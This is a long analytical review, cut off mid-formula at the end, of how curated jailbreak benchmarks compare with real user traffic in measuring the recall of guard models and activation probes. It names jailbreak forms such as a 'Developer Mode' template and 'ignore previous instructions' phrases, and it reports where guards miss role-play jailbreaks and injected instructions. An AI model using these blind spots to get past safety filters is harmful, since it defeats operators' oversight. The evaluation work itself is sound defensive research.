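# How well curated jailbreak benchmarks predict the detection of real-world attacks

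## Guard models, test prompts and miss rates

A large language model (LLM) generates text in reply to a prompt. Companies that offer one as a chatbot train it to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with fraud or with building a weapon, but users keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that are worded so that the model complies anyway. Many operators therefore add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels each prompt, and often each reply, as harmful or safe so that the operator can block harmful ones. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of filtering as the most widely used defence in production.

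Guard developers publish the share of harmful prompts that their guard catches, nearly always measured on test sets that researchers wrote or generated. Operators need to know the share it catches among the harmful prompts that users and attackers send. The gap between the two rates depends partly on the guard and partly on where the test prompts came from.

### From a prompt to a decision

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is a good example of the mechanism. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 2 7B, to classify messages using a structured prompt. The prompt specifies whether to judge the user's messages or the chatbot's, lists and describes numbered categories of unsafe content, includes the conversation, and specifies the format of the answer. The guard generates "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds a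 second line with the numbers of the violated categories.

Llama Guard is a language model, so it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability it gives to "unsafe" as its first token serves as a score between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, say 0.5, and blocks every prompt that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful prompts but also blocks more harmless ones, so the guard's catch rate depends on the threshold.

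Since the list of categories (the taxonomy) is part of the input, an operator can replace it without retraining the model. Inan and colleagues prepared the model for this by editing its training examples. They deleted categories that the prompt did not violate from some examples, and in others they deleted the violated categories and changed the label to "safe". The same prompt can be harmful under one policy and safe under another, which matters when testing a guard against labels from a different policy. They used 13,997 prompts with replies for training and testing. The prompts were the opening human messages of conversations in a harmlessness dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Meta's red team (staff who attack the company's own systems to find faults) labelled them, marking about 48% of the prompts as unsafe.

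WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, works without a taxonomy in its input. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained it to read a prompt and a reply and answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful. It learned what counts as harmful from 86,759 training examples. Language models generated the prompts or replies in about 87% of them, human annotators wrote about 11%, and only 1,888 prompts (about 2%) came from logs of real conversations.

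For the synthetic part, the team gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a risk category and a narrow topic and asked it to write realistic harmful requests. They also had it write harmless requests that look alarming or touch on sensitive subjects. For the jailbreaks, they searched real chat logs for suspicious prompts, had GPT-4 extract the tactics in them, and rewrote the plain requests using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. Rao and colleagues concede that this machine-written text may not match what people naturally type.

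Some guards built on language models occasionally answer the prompt instead of classifying it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports this failure in 13.6% of outputs from Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% of outputs from Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. Testers must decide whether to count an output without a verdict as a miss, and their decision affects the published catch rate.

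### Counting the errors

Suppose a guard screens 10,000 prompts, of which 200 are harmful. The counts here are invented.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless prompts | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

- Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags: 190/200, or 95%.
- The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful prompts that it lets through: 10/200, or 5%. It always equals one minus recall.
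- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags: 98/9,800, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful: 190/288, or 66%.
- F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which here gives 78%.
- Prevalence is the share of all prompts that are harmful: 200/10,000, or 2%.

Recall and the false-positive rate each use a single row of the table, so adding more harmless prompts of the same kind changes neither. Precision and F1 use both rows and depend heavily on prevalence. On a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, the same guard, with the same 5% miss rate and 1% false-positive rate, flags 95 harmful prompts and one harmless prompt. Precision rises to 99% and F1 to 97% only because a larger share of the prompts is harmful.

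In a set with no harmless prompts, precision is always 100%, and F1 reduces to 2R/(1 + R), where R is recall. Such sets are common. Two of the five public prompt sets that Rao and colleagues use to compare guards contain only harmful prompts, and a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect F1 on both. If a guard's F1 is lower on real conversations than on a set like that, the drop may come from false alarms, with no change in misses, so judging recall requires converting the F1 scores or replacing them.

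Low prevalence also affects recall indirectly, through the threshold. When nearly all prompts are harmless, even a 1% false-positive rate blocks many customers, so the operator has to set the threshold high. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports recall at a threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts. A detector can have very poor recall at that threshold despite a high AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt. On the paper's private English test set, two versions of Meta's detector PromptGuard have almost the same AUC, 0.987 and 0.98, but at the 1% threshold the older version catches 21.2% of attacks and the newer one 97.5%.

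A miss rate may also cover replies. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, report a false-negative rate of 60.9% for Llama Guard, but they used it to judge from the prompt and the reply together whether an attack had succeeded. That rate is of little use for estimating how many harmful prompts the guard would miss when screening them before they reach the model.

### Where test prompts come from

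Researchers write or choose the prompts in a curated set. To build HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues condensed the usage policies of four AI companies into a guide and then wrote 510 harmful behaviours by hand: 200 standard requests, 100 about copyright, 100 with a supporting text and 110 with an image. JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues, pairs each of 100 harmful behaviours with a harmless one on the same topic. Of the harmful behaviours, 55 are new, 18 come from an older set, AdvBench, and 27 come from HarmBench and a related competition, so good results on both benchmarks are not independent confirmations.

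SimpleSafetyTests consists of 100 short English prompts on five subjects, including suicide, scams and child abuse. Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) wrote all the prompts themselves and took none from real conversations. They acknowledge that real users may rarely write such blunt prompts, and that a clean result shows only that the test found no problem.

In October 2026, the industry consortium MLCommons published a newer benchmark, described in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026). It applies twelve known jailbreak techniques to 264 plain requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards, and tests the replies of chat systems with or without a guard attached. The attack prompts are secret so that developers cannot train on them.

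Synthetic sets are curated sets whose prompts a language model generated. (Vidgen and colleagues use the word more loosely and call their handwritten prompts synthetic too.) The main example here is WildGuardTest, which has 810 harmful and 946 harmless prompts. They come from the same generation process as WildGuard's training data, which gives WildGuard an advantage on this test. Three annotators labelled each prompt, and the majority decided. Human labelling makes the labels more trustworthy, but it doesn't make the prompts more like real ones.

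In-the-wild collections consist of jailbreaks that people posted online. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes one such collection, JailbreakHub, which contains 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and existing datasets. It counts 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, largely based on labels supplied by users, such as the "jailbreak" tag on the site FlowGPT. Real people wrote these prompts, which is a clear advantage over the curated sets. But the collection includes only what people chose to share, so it misses working methods that attackers keep private. It also doesn't show how often each prompt was used, since a template that thousands of people copied may appear only once, just like one that nobody used. The 9% share of jailbreaks in the collection is therefore not an estimate of how common they are in any chatbot's traffic.

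Real-user traffic means the prompts that a deployed system receives, or a random sample of them. The best-known public sample is *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), drawn at random from the opening prompts that people sent to a public demonstration of the open-source chatbot Vicuna over two weeks in spring 2023. Of its 10,166 prompts, 7.1% are toxic and 1.75% are jailbreak attempts. To save labour, the team used an automatic tool to label the most obviously harmless prompts and labelled the rest by hand. Guard tests often use only the hand-labelled part of the test half, where the toxic share is higher, at 362 of 2,853 prompts (about 13%).

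Lin and colleagues would have preferred traffic from the large commercial chatbots, whose users may well differ from people trying out a research demo, but they had no access to it. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, also consider direct testing on providers' traffic the most accurate method, but rule it out for privacy reasons. Most of the evidence from outside the companies therefore relies on substitutes for that traffic.

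### Harmful content and jailbreak form

Even with ideal prompts, test designers have to decide what the guard should detect. The target could be harmful content, where the user asks for something the policy forbids, or the jailbreak form, where the wording is meant to switch off the chat model's safety training. Piet and colleagues describe a malicious prompt as an exploit (the trick) joined to a payload (the harmful request). A well-known exploit from 2023 tells ChatGPT to act as a version of itself in "Developer Mode" and ends with an empty slot for the user's question. With the slot still empty, this template is a positive for a detector of jailbreak form and a negative for a detector of harmful content. The labels are reversed for "Write a spear phishing email that actually works", a prompt from SimpleSafetyTests.

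Guard models differ in what they are designed to detect. Llama Guard's categories all describe content. Chennabasappa and colleagues narrowed PromptGuard 2 to explicit jailbreak techniques, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. If a study tests both guards on one dataset with one set of labels, at least some of the decisions it counts as misses will be correct by the guard's own standard.

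In-the-wild collections can easily produce misleading miss rates. Among 2,674 distinct prompts labelled as jailbreaks in JailbreakHub, Piet and colleagues found 866 reusable templates without a harmful request and 72 with one. (They count more jailbreaks in the collection than Shen and colleagues report.) Most of the other prompts were role-play stories, often sexual, written for a single purpose. To build a usable test, they had to insert harmful requests from other datasets into the templates. Running a content guard on the raw collection and counting every unflagged prompt as a miss would give a high miss rate with very little meaning.

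The curated sets HarmBench and JailbreakBench, by contrast, supply plain harmful requests, and researchers add the jailbreak with separate attack methods. Rao and colleagues test guards on 239 of the plain HarmBench requests, so a high score there shows that a guard recognises harmful subjects in plain words, but not whether it recognises them in disguise.

ToxicChat labels toxicity and jailbreaking separately, and Lin and colleagues observe that a good toxicity detector may be poor at detecting jailbreaks. Later users of the data often want a single verdict, but *CourtGuard* (2026), which includes an audit of several safety datasets, warns that merging the two labels can create systematic disagreement, especially where the chatbot refused the jailbreak attempt.

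The form of a prompt can also inflate a guard model's benchmark score. Maple and colleagues treat hazard and attack as independent dimensions, and they note that a system can learn to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the content is harmless. Three of the eight models they tested gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to the plain requests, and they suggest refusals triggered by the form as one possible explanation. A guard model that did the same would have excellent recall on a jailbreak benchmark, but in deployment it would block many legitimate prompts from people such as novelists and game designers. Only harmless prompts in jailbreak form can reveal this problem, and WildGuardTest is unusual in including several hundred of them.

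### What a 5% miss rate leaves open

Suppose a guard model misses 5 of the 100 harmful prompts in a curated set. If those prompts were a random sample of a larger population, sampling error alone would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 11.3% for the miss rate in that population. But a curated set is not a random sample, and the interval does not account for differences between the researchers' prompts and those that users write.

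A guard's recall can differ between a benchmark and real use even if the guard behaves consistently. Overall recall is the average of the recall on each kind of harmful prompt, weighted by how common that kind is. Say the guard catches 99% of plain harmful requests and 59% of disguised ones. On a curated set that is nine-tenths plain, recall is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%. If half of the harmful prompts in use are disguised, recall drops to 79% and the miss rate rises from 5% to 21%. If nearly all of them are plain, the guard does better in use than on the benchmark. Real prompts of each kind may also be harder or easier than curated ones because of slang, length or tricks newer than the test. Such differences between the prompts in the test and those in use are called distribution shift. They also affect conformal calibration, a method of setting the threshold so that the miss rate stays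 under a chosen limit. Its guarantee applies to prompts like the ones it was calibrated on, so the miss rate may exceed the limit when real prompts differ.

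## Published scores on curated and real-user prompts

A simple way to look for this gap is to compare one guard's published scores on curated sets with its score on prompts from real users. The real-user score usually comes from ToxicChat, the sample of prompts to the Vicuna demo. Most developers publish only F1, which also counts false alarms, so a difference in F1 may not reflect a difference in how many attacks the guard detects. Few have published recall on ToxicChat, but for several other guards the available numbers narrow the range of possible recall values.

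### Moderation tools on ToxicChat in 2023

Lin and colleagues ran four existing detectors on the hand-labelled test prompts: OpenAI's moderation tool, Google's Perspective API, and two open classifiers for abusive language, HateBERT and ToxDectRoberta. They also trained a small language model, RoBERTa-base, on several older toxicity datasets in turn, and then on the training half of ToxicChat. The last two rows show this model's results when trained on RealToxicPrompts, one of the older datasets, and when trained on ToxicChat.

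| Detector | Precision | Recall | Recall on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 84.3% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| Perspective API | 90.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 60.5% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| RoBERTa trained on RealToxicPrompts | 36.9% | 67.5% | 37.7% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% |

OpenAI's tool missed 88% of the toxic prompts. Lin and colleagues attribute this to differences between chatbots and social media, the source of most earlier toxicity data. People on social media state their views, while chatbot users ask questions or give instructions, so a toxic prompt can look like a friendly request.

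But OpenAI's tool also missed most of the harmful requests in two curated sets. Rao and colleagues (2024) measured an F1 of 9.6 out of 100 on HarmBench. Every prompt in that set is harmful, so recall equals F1/(2 − F1), or 5%. The same conversion gives 46% on SimpleSafetyTests. The tool's 11.7% recall on ToxicChat is therefore weak evidence that real prompts are harder to detect than curated ones, though it is good evidence that a tool for spotting abusive text makes a poor guard.

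Thresholds also kept recall low. Lin and colleagues used the recommended settings, including a threshold of 0.7 for Perspective. In an earlier trial, a threshold of about 0.04 had missed only one of 48 toxic prompts, but it flagged 39% of all prompts in the first batch of data.

In the two RoBERTa rows, training on real prompts doubled precision on toxic prompts but barely changed recall, so the benefit for ordinary toxicity was fewer false alarms. For jailbreaks, it more than doubled recall.

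### Seven systems in 2024

Rao and colleagues published a broader comparison when they released WildGuard. It includes the first two versions of Llama Guard, the stricter (Defensive) and more lenient (Permissive) versions of Nvidia's Aegis-Guard, and GPT-4 prompted to classify. Newer guards have since replaced these, but the table is still useful because it covers the same systems on several kinds of prompts. The last column is converted from the HarmBench F1.

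| System | ToxicChat F1 | WildGuardTest F1 | HarmBench F1 | HarmBench recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 73.0 | 71.5 | 70.5 | 54% |
| WildGuard | 70.8 | 88.9 | 98.9 | 98% |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 70.0 | 78.5 | 77.7 | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 68.3 | 87.9 | 100 | 100% |
| Llama Guard | 61.6 | 56.0 | 67.2 | 51% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 47.1 | 70.9 | 94.0 | 89% |
| OpenAI moderation | 25.4 | 12.1 | 9.6 | 5% |

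WildGuard scores 28 points lower on ToxicChat than on HarmBench, and GPT-4 scores 32 points lower. Aegis-Guard Permissive, which misses nearly half of the HarmBench prompts, has the highest score on ToxicChat.

Between Llama Guard's first and second versions, F1 rose from 67.2 to 94.0 on HarmBench but fell from 61.6 to 47.1 on ToxicChat. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) found nearly the same fall in F1 on ToxicChat, along with a drop in AUC from 0.955 to 0.876. AUC does not depend on the threshold or the share of harmful prompts, so the second version was worse at telling ToxicChat's harmful prompts from its harmless ones, at least as Padhi and colleagues label them. They count a prompt as harmful if it is toxic or a jailbreak attempt.

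Rao and colleagues also retrained WildGuard without the small share of real-user prompts in its training data. Its ToxicChat F1 fell by 10.3 points, to 60.5, while its WildGuardTest F1 went from 88.9 to 88.7. The average over five public sets, including ToxicChat, fell from 86.1 to 83.9, so the other four lost only about one point in total. Removing the synthetic jailbreaks instead lowered the score on the jailbreak part of WildGuardTest by 8.4 points and the public average by only 1.5.

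This is the clearest evidence in the 2024 results that curated scores can miss a real change in a guard. The curated scores alone gave almost no reason to keep the real prompts. However, the gain may be partly specific to the Vicuna demo's users, because the group behind that demo also collected one of the two chat logs that supplied these prompts. The results are also reported as F1, so it is unclear whether the retrained guard missed more harmful prompts or flagged more harmless ones.

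### How harmless prompts lower F1

Take a guard with recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and suppose that both stay exactly the same on every set. With prevalence p, recall r and false-positive rate f,

F1 = 2pr / (p + pr + (1 − p)f).

| Share of harmful prompts | Example | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | HarmBench | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 46% | WildGuardTest | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 12.7% | Hand-labelled ToxicChat test prompts | 0.72 | 0.80 |
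| 7.1% | ToxicChat as a whole | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 1% | Invented traffic | 0.15 | 0.26 |

A hypothetical guard that catches nine in ten harmful prompts in both HarmBench and the whole of ToxicChat could have an F1 of 0.95 on HarmBench but only 0.70 on ToxicChat because of false alarms. WildGuard's actual scores are consistent with this explanation. It could have the same 98% recall on ToxicChat's hand-labelled test prompts as on HarmBench and still have an F1 of 0.708 if it flagged about 11% of harmless prompts. If it flagged no harmless prompts, the same F1 would mean a recall of only 55%.

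*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) presents a small classifier with 89.5% recall but only 54.1% precision on ToxicChat, for an F1 of 67. The same recall on an all-harmful set would give an F1 of 94. Choosing a better threshold on held-out data raised the ToxicChat F1 to 75.

F1 can also improve without a guard detecting anything new. *Semalith v1.4* (Addagada, 2026) describes a classifier with separate labels for attacks, general harm and ordinary banking questions. An early version counted banking questions as flagged. Correcting this error raised its ToxicChat F1 by 10.5 points without retraining. The correction could only remove flags, so recall cannot have risen.

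### Do curated sets rank guards correctly?

An operator choosing between guards may only need to rank them correctly. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Across the seven systems in Rao and colleagues' table, ToxicChat F1 has a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with WildGuardTest F1 and 0.36 with HarmBench F1.

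With only seven systems, a correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. OpenAI's moderation tool also strongly influences the correlations because it comes last on all three sets. Without it, the correlations fall to 0.54 for WildGuardTest and about zero for HarmBench.

*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 versions of nine guard families on the same three sets, with similar results. For the largest model from each family, in the more lenient setting where there is a choice, ToxicChat F1 has a correlation of 0.20 with WildGuardTest and −0.28 with HarmBench. Across all 19 versions, the correlations are about zero and −0.46. Liu and colleagues built their guard on another one in the table, so the families aren't fully independent and the exact values deserve little weight. Still, nothing in these results suggests that a high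 HarmBench score predicts a high ToxicChat F1.

False alarms lower F1 on ToxicChat but not on HarmBench, so a guard could easily have high recall on both sets and a poor F1 on ToxicChat. Whether HarmBench predicts recall on ToxicChat is therefore a separate question from whether it predicts F1 there.

### Recall of current guards

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a higher F1 in the mode with lower recall. It sorts prompts into safe, unsafe and controversial, and counts controversial prompts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. According to Liu and colleagues, the 8B version has average recall of 94.9% in strict mode and 78.0% in loose mode over six prompt sets. Its average F1 is 76.5 in strict mode and 83.7 in loose mode. An operator who chose loose mode for its higher F1 would let through about four times as many harmful prompts as in strict mode.

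The headline averages in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) are also too favourable, because they use the better mode on each benchmark, whereas an operator has to choose one mode in advance.

Liu and colleagues don't list recall on ToxicChat separately, but their other numbers limit what it could be. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so recall is at least F1/(2 − F1). They also give each guard's average recall over the six sets. If that average weights the sets by size, as their F1 average does, ToxicChat makes up 41% of it. The highest and lowest recall the guard could have on the other five sets then give a range for its recall on ToxicChat. The table below shows the results, with HarmBench recall converted from F1.

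| Guard | HarmBench recall | ToxicChat F1 | Possible ToxicChat recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 98% | 54.0 | 37–60% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 95% | 51.2 | 34–67% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 70.7 | 77–100% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, loose | 98% | 83.0 | 71–86% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | 100% | 69.2 | 87–100% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason 8B | 68% | 76.9 | 80–100% |

Both Llama Guards catch at least 95% of HarmBench but at most about two-thirds of the harmful prompts in ToxicChat. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard's F1 drops mostly because of false alarms, and its recall falls by at most 13 points. YuFeng-XGuard-Reason catches a larger share of the real prompts than of the curated ones.

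The HarmBench ranking by recall is also wrong for at least some pairs of guards. Llama Guard 3 scores thirty points higher than YuFeng-XGuard-Reason on HarmBench but at least twenty points lower on ToxicChat. Differences in policy probably explain some of this. The HarmBench prompts include requests for copyrighted text, which a guard will let through if its policy doesn't cover copyright.

A similar mismatch may explain part of Llama Guard's poor result on ToxicChat. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) found that Llama Guard 4 missed 19% of prompts classed as violence, but 81% of those classed as harassment and 88% of those classed as profanity. ToxicChat's labels cover toxic language in general, so Llama Guard may be passing some rude prompts that its own policy allows. An operator who wants to block only dangerous requests would not count those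 as misses.

Harsh and colleagues directly report recall on 103 curated prompts from HarmBench and 154 from StrongREJECT, a collection of forbidden requests. *CourtGuard* reports recall on a set of attacks in nine styles with human-checked labels.

| Guard | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | Nine attack styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 92% | 93% | 79% |
| WildGuard | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | 100% | 55% | not tested |
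| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 99% | 100% | not tested |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81% | 83% | 90% |

Curated sets give clearly different results. Qwen3Guard catches every HarmBench prompt but barely half of StrongREJECT, which Harsh and colleagues attribute to dataset-specific biases. Results for gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open guard model, depend heavily on the policy the operator writes into the prompt. Harsh and colleagues gave it a policy for each of their harm categories. In the test of nine attack styles, its policy matched the standard used for the labels, which *CourtGuard* gives as one reason for the model's good result.

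Harsh and colleagues also tested the guards on two much larger sets, where recall was far lower. Llama Guard 4 caught 63% of the harmful prompts from BeaverTails and 22% from RealToxicityPrompts, while gpt-oss-safeguard caught 36% and 20%. These results are poor substitutes for recall on real-user traffic. RealToxicityPrompts is web text, labelled automatically by averaging the Perspective scores of the prompt and its continuation. BeaverTails annotators judged each prompt together with a chatbot's reply, but Harsh and colleagues tested the guards on prompts alone, so some of the misses may be harmless questions that received harmful answers.

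*Exstill* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-safeguard has an F1 of 74.0 on ToxicChat, which implies a recall of at least 59%, and an average F1 of 86.3 over English prompt sets. In the same tests, Qwen3Guard 4B has an F1 of 83.1 on ToxicChat and 89.9 on average, and Llama Guard 4 has 50.9 and 75.8. All three guards do worse on ToxicChat than on average, by 7 to 25 points. Padhi and colleagues measured a ToxicChat F1 of 64.9 for the first Granite Guardian 8B model, which is older than the version in the table above. That F1 implies a recall of at least 48%.

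*CourtGuard* is a rare paper that reports one system's recall on both curated and real-user prompts. In its method, several language models debate whether a text breaks a written policy. The method catches up to 95.7% of the attacks in the nine-style set but 59% of the harmful prompts in a sample of 270 from ToxicChat. The ToxicChat sample is small, and the two sets use different labelling standards, so the 37-point difference can't be attributed to the prompts alone.

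Test set-up can matter as much as the choice of guard. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a ToxicChat F1 of only 26 for Llama Guard 4 and 30 for Llama Guard 3, about half of what Liu and colleagues found. A different share of harmless prompts could explain only part of this. If one study used only the hand-labelled test prompts and the other used the whole test half, Llama Guard 4's F1 would fall from 51 to no lower than about 36, even if it flagged the extra harmless prompts as often as the rest. The studies must also differ in some other way, perhaps in which labels count as harmful or how the guard receives the prompt. Scores from different papers are therefore unreliable for measuring a gap, and comparisons within a single study deserve more trust.

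### Jailbreaks in ToxicChat

Results are much better on ToxicChat's jailbreaks than on its harmful prompts in general. Granite Guardian checks for whichever risk its prompt defines, and Padhi and colleagues report that it has 100% recall on ToxicChat's jailbreak prompts when that risk is jailbreaking. The test half contains about 90 of these prompts, so the true miss rate could still plausibly be up to about 4%.

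Liu and colleagues also tested guards on 89 adversarial prompts from ToxicChat. The F1 scores are consistent with all 89 being labeled harmful, so recall can be calculated from them. GuardReasoner 8B, a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a label, catches 80 of them, or 90%. Liu and colleagues' own 8B guard catches 81. GuardReasoner does at least as well on these real jailbreaks as on the curated requests in HarmBench, where its recall is 85%. But both guards' training data included the training half of ToxicChat, which makes this test easier than one with prompts from a new group of users.

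The result for Granite Guardian has a different weakness, since Padhi and colleagues give no false-positive rate for the jailbreak setting. A detector that flagged every prompt would also have perfect recall. Addagada reports that Meta's PromptGuard 2 came close to doing this, with near-perfect recall on attack sets but 98% of harmless ToxicChat prompts flagged too. That false-positive rate is hard to reconcile with the detector's strong results in Meta's own tests, so Addagada, who licenses a competing classifier, may have set it up incorrectly.

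All the jailbreaks in ToxicChat date from spring 2023, so developers of later guards have had plenty of time to collect similar ones. High recall on them is good evidence that guards now recognise the tricks of that period, which OpenAI's tool almost entirely missed at the time. It is much weaker evidence that they detect newer jailbreaks.

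## Experiments that keep whole datasets out of training

GuardReasoner catches 90% of ToxicChat's jailbreaks, but its training data included half of ToxicChat. Researchers can't tell from a benchmark score alone how much of a guard's recall depends on this kind of overlap, but they can find out by keeping an entire dataset out of training and using it only for testing.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

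In ordinary cross-validation, researchers pool all their datasets and divide the prompts at random into, say, five parts. They train a classifier on four parts, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every part has served as the test. Because each dataset contributes prompts to all five parts, the classifier always trains on prompts with the same authors, templates and formatting as those in the test.

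Leave-one-dataset-out testing divides the prompts by source instead:

1. Set aside one dataset with all its prompts.
2. Train a new classifier on all the other datasets.
3. Test it on the dataset that was set aside.
4. Put that dataset back and repeat with the next one, until each has served as the test.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied this procedure to 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Two datasets share a password-guarding task and count as one, which leaves 17 tests. The attacks include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails, documents or tool outputs that an AI agent reads.

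Researchers also wrote or gathered the withheld dataset, so it is only a proxy for real-user traffic. Fomin notes that the test understates the gap in deployment if the datasets share a methodology, and that it can overstate or understate the gap if they don't resemble production traffic.

### Results for activation probes

Fomin mainly studies activation probes, which work differently from text guards such as Llama Guard. As a language model processes a prompt, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier, here a logistic regression, that calculates a score from those numbers. Probes take little enough compute to retrain 17 times. A guard with billions of trainable weights may not lose the same amount of performance on a new dataset.

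The table compares AUC (how well the scores separate malicious from harmless prompts) under the two procedures.

| Language model | Cross-validation | Dataset withheld | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Six of the datasets have an official test split, so Fomin could also compare accuracy on each one with and without that dataset in training. The gap ranged from 1.2 points on SafeGuard to 25.4 points on Jayavibhav, a set of prompt injections and jailbreaks. The exact gaps are a little uncertain because the two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples of its prompts.

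Mosscap, one of the six, contains only attempts to extract a password, so accuracy on it equals recall. When it was kept out of training, recall fell from 99.5% to 79.4%, so the miss rate rose about fortyfold, from 0.5% to 20.6%. Enron contains only ordinary business emails, and its false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. An unfamiliar source can therefore increase either misses or false positives.

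*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports even larger losses for similar probes. Their accuracy exceeded 98% on familiar data and dropped by 15 to 99 points on unfamiliar data. However, these figures measure accuracy, so the losses may include false alarms as well as misses.

In Fomin's tests, recall varied widely across the six withheld datasets that contain only attacks. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B at a threshold of 0.5, where the probe flagged about 7% of prompts in the harmless datasets.

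| Withheld dataset | Contents | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Instructions planted in tool outputs | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Plain harmful requests | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 79.4% |
| LLMail | Instructions planted in emails | 71.4% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with a supporting text | 42.8% |

AdvBench and HarmBench both consist mostly of undisguised requests, yet the probe caught more than twice as large a share of AdvBench. A quarter of the 400 HarmBench prompts are requests for copyrighted text that otherwise look harmless, which may explain part of the gap. But even if the probe missed all 100 of those, it would still have missed about 129 of the other 300, or 43%. Using a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, raised HarmBench recall only to between 46% and 52%.

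Withholding one dataset at a time can still overstate a detector's performance if similar datasets remain in the training data. When Fomin withheld AdvBench and HarmBench together, recall on the two fell from 71% to 45%. For jailbreaks, however, withholding the whole category only lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 69.8%.

Thresholds didn't transfer well either. The threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on Jayavibhav, so a threshold tuned on one dataset may not suit another.

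### Recall when false alarms must be rare

David and Fomin (*Prompted to Discriminate*, 2026) repeated the leave-one-dataset-out test on 13 datasets, nine of which contain attacks. They measured recall at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts. They also tried following the user's message with a short instruction to classify it as malicious or benign, and reading the model's activations at the end of that instruction.

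The table gives their results with Llama 3.1 8B for five of the withheld datasets.

| Withheld dataset | AUC | Recall | Recall with added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.983 | 77.7% | 94.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 0.917 | 18.0% | 42.7% |
| Yanismiraoui | 0.892 | 15.9% | 52.5% |
| Mosscap | 0.828 | 4.9% | 31.6% |
| HarmBench | 0.809 | 24.2% | 44.8% |

On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreaks that often use role play, the plain probe has an AUC above 0.9 but misses 82% of attacks. Averaged over all nine attack datasets, the added instruction raised recall from 31% to 51% with Llama, from 18% to 42% with Gemma 4 12B and from 30% to 35% with Qwen 3.5 9B. David and Fomin warn that recall at a single strict threshold is noisy, and they don't claim to have closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. All the test prompts come from public datasets, although the paper's subtitle refers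 to probes "in the wild".

### Features that identify the dataset

Of the 17 datasets in the main experiment, six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. A classifier can label prompts from these 11 datasets correctly by recognising their source, without interpreting their meaning. This can produce a high score on a random split, but not on a dataset withheld from training.

Fomin tested whether a model's activations contain enough information to identify the dataset a prompt came from. A classifier trained on features from a sparse autoencoder named the correct dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. A sparse autoencoder converts activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and each feature ideally represents a single concept. A classifier trained on the raw activations was 89.1% accurate.

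Next, Fomin looked for individual features whose importance depends on a particular dataset. If w<sub>j</sub> is the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the data, and w<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> is its weight without dataset i, the feature's retention is

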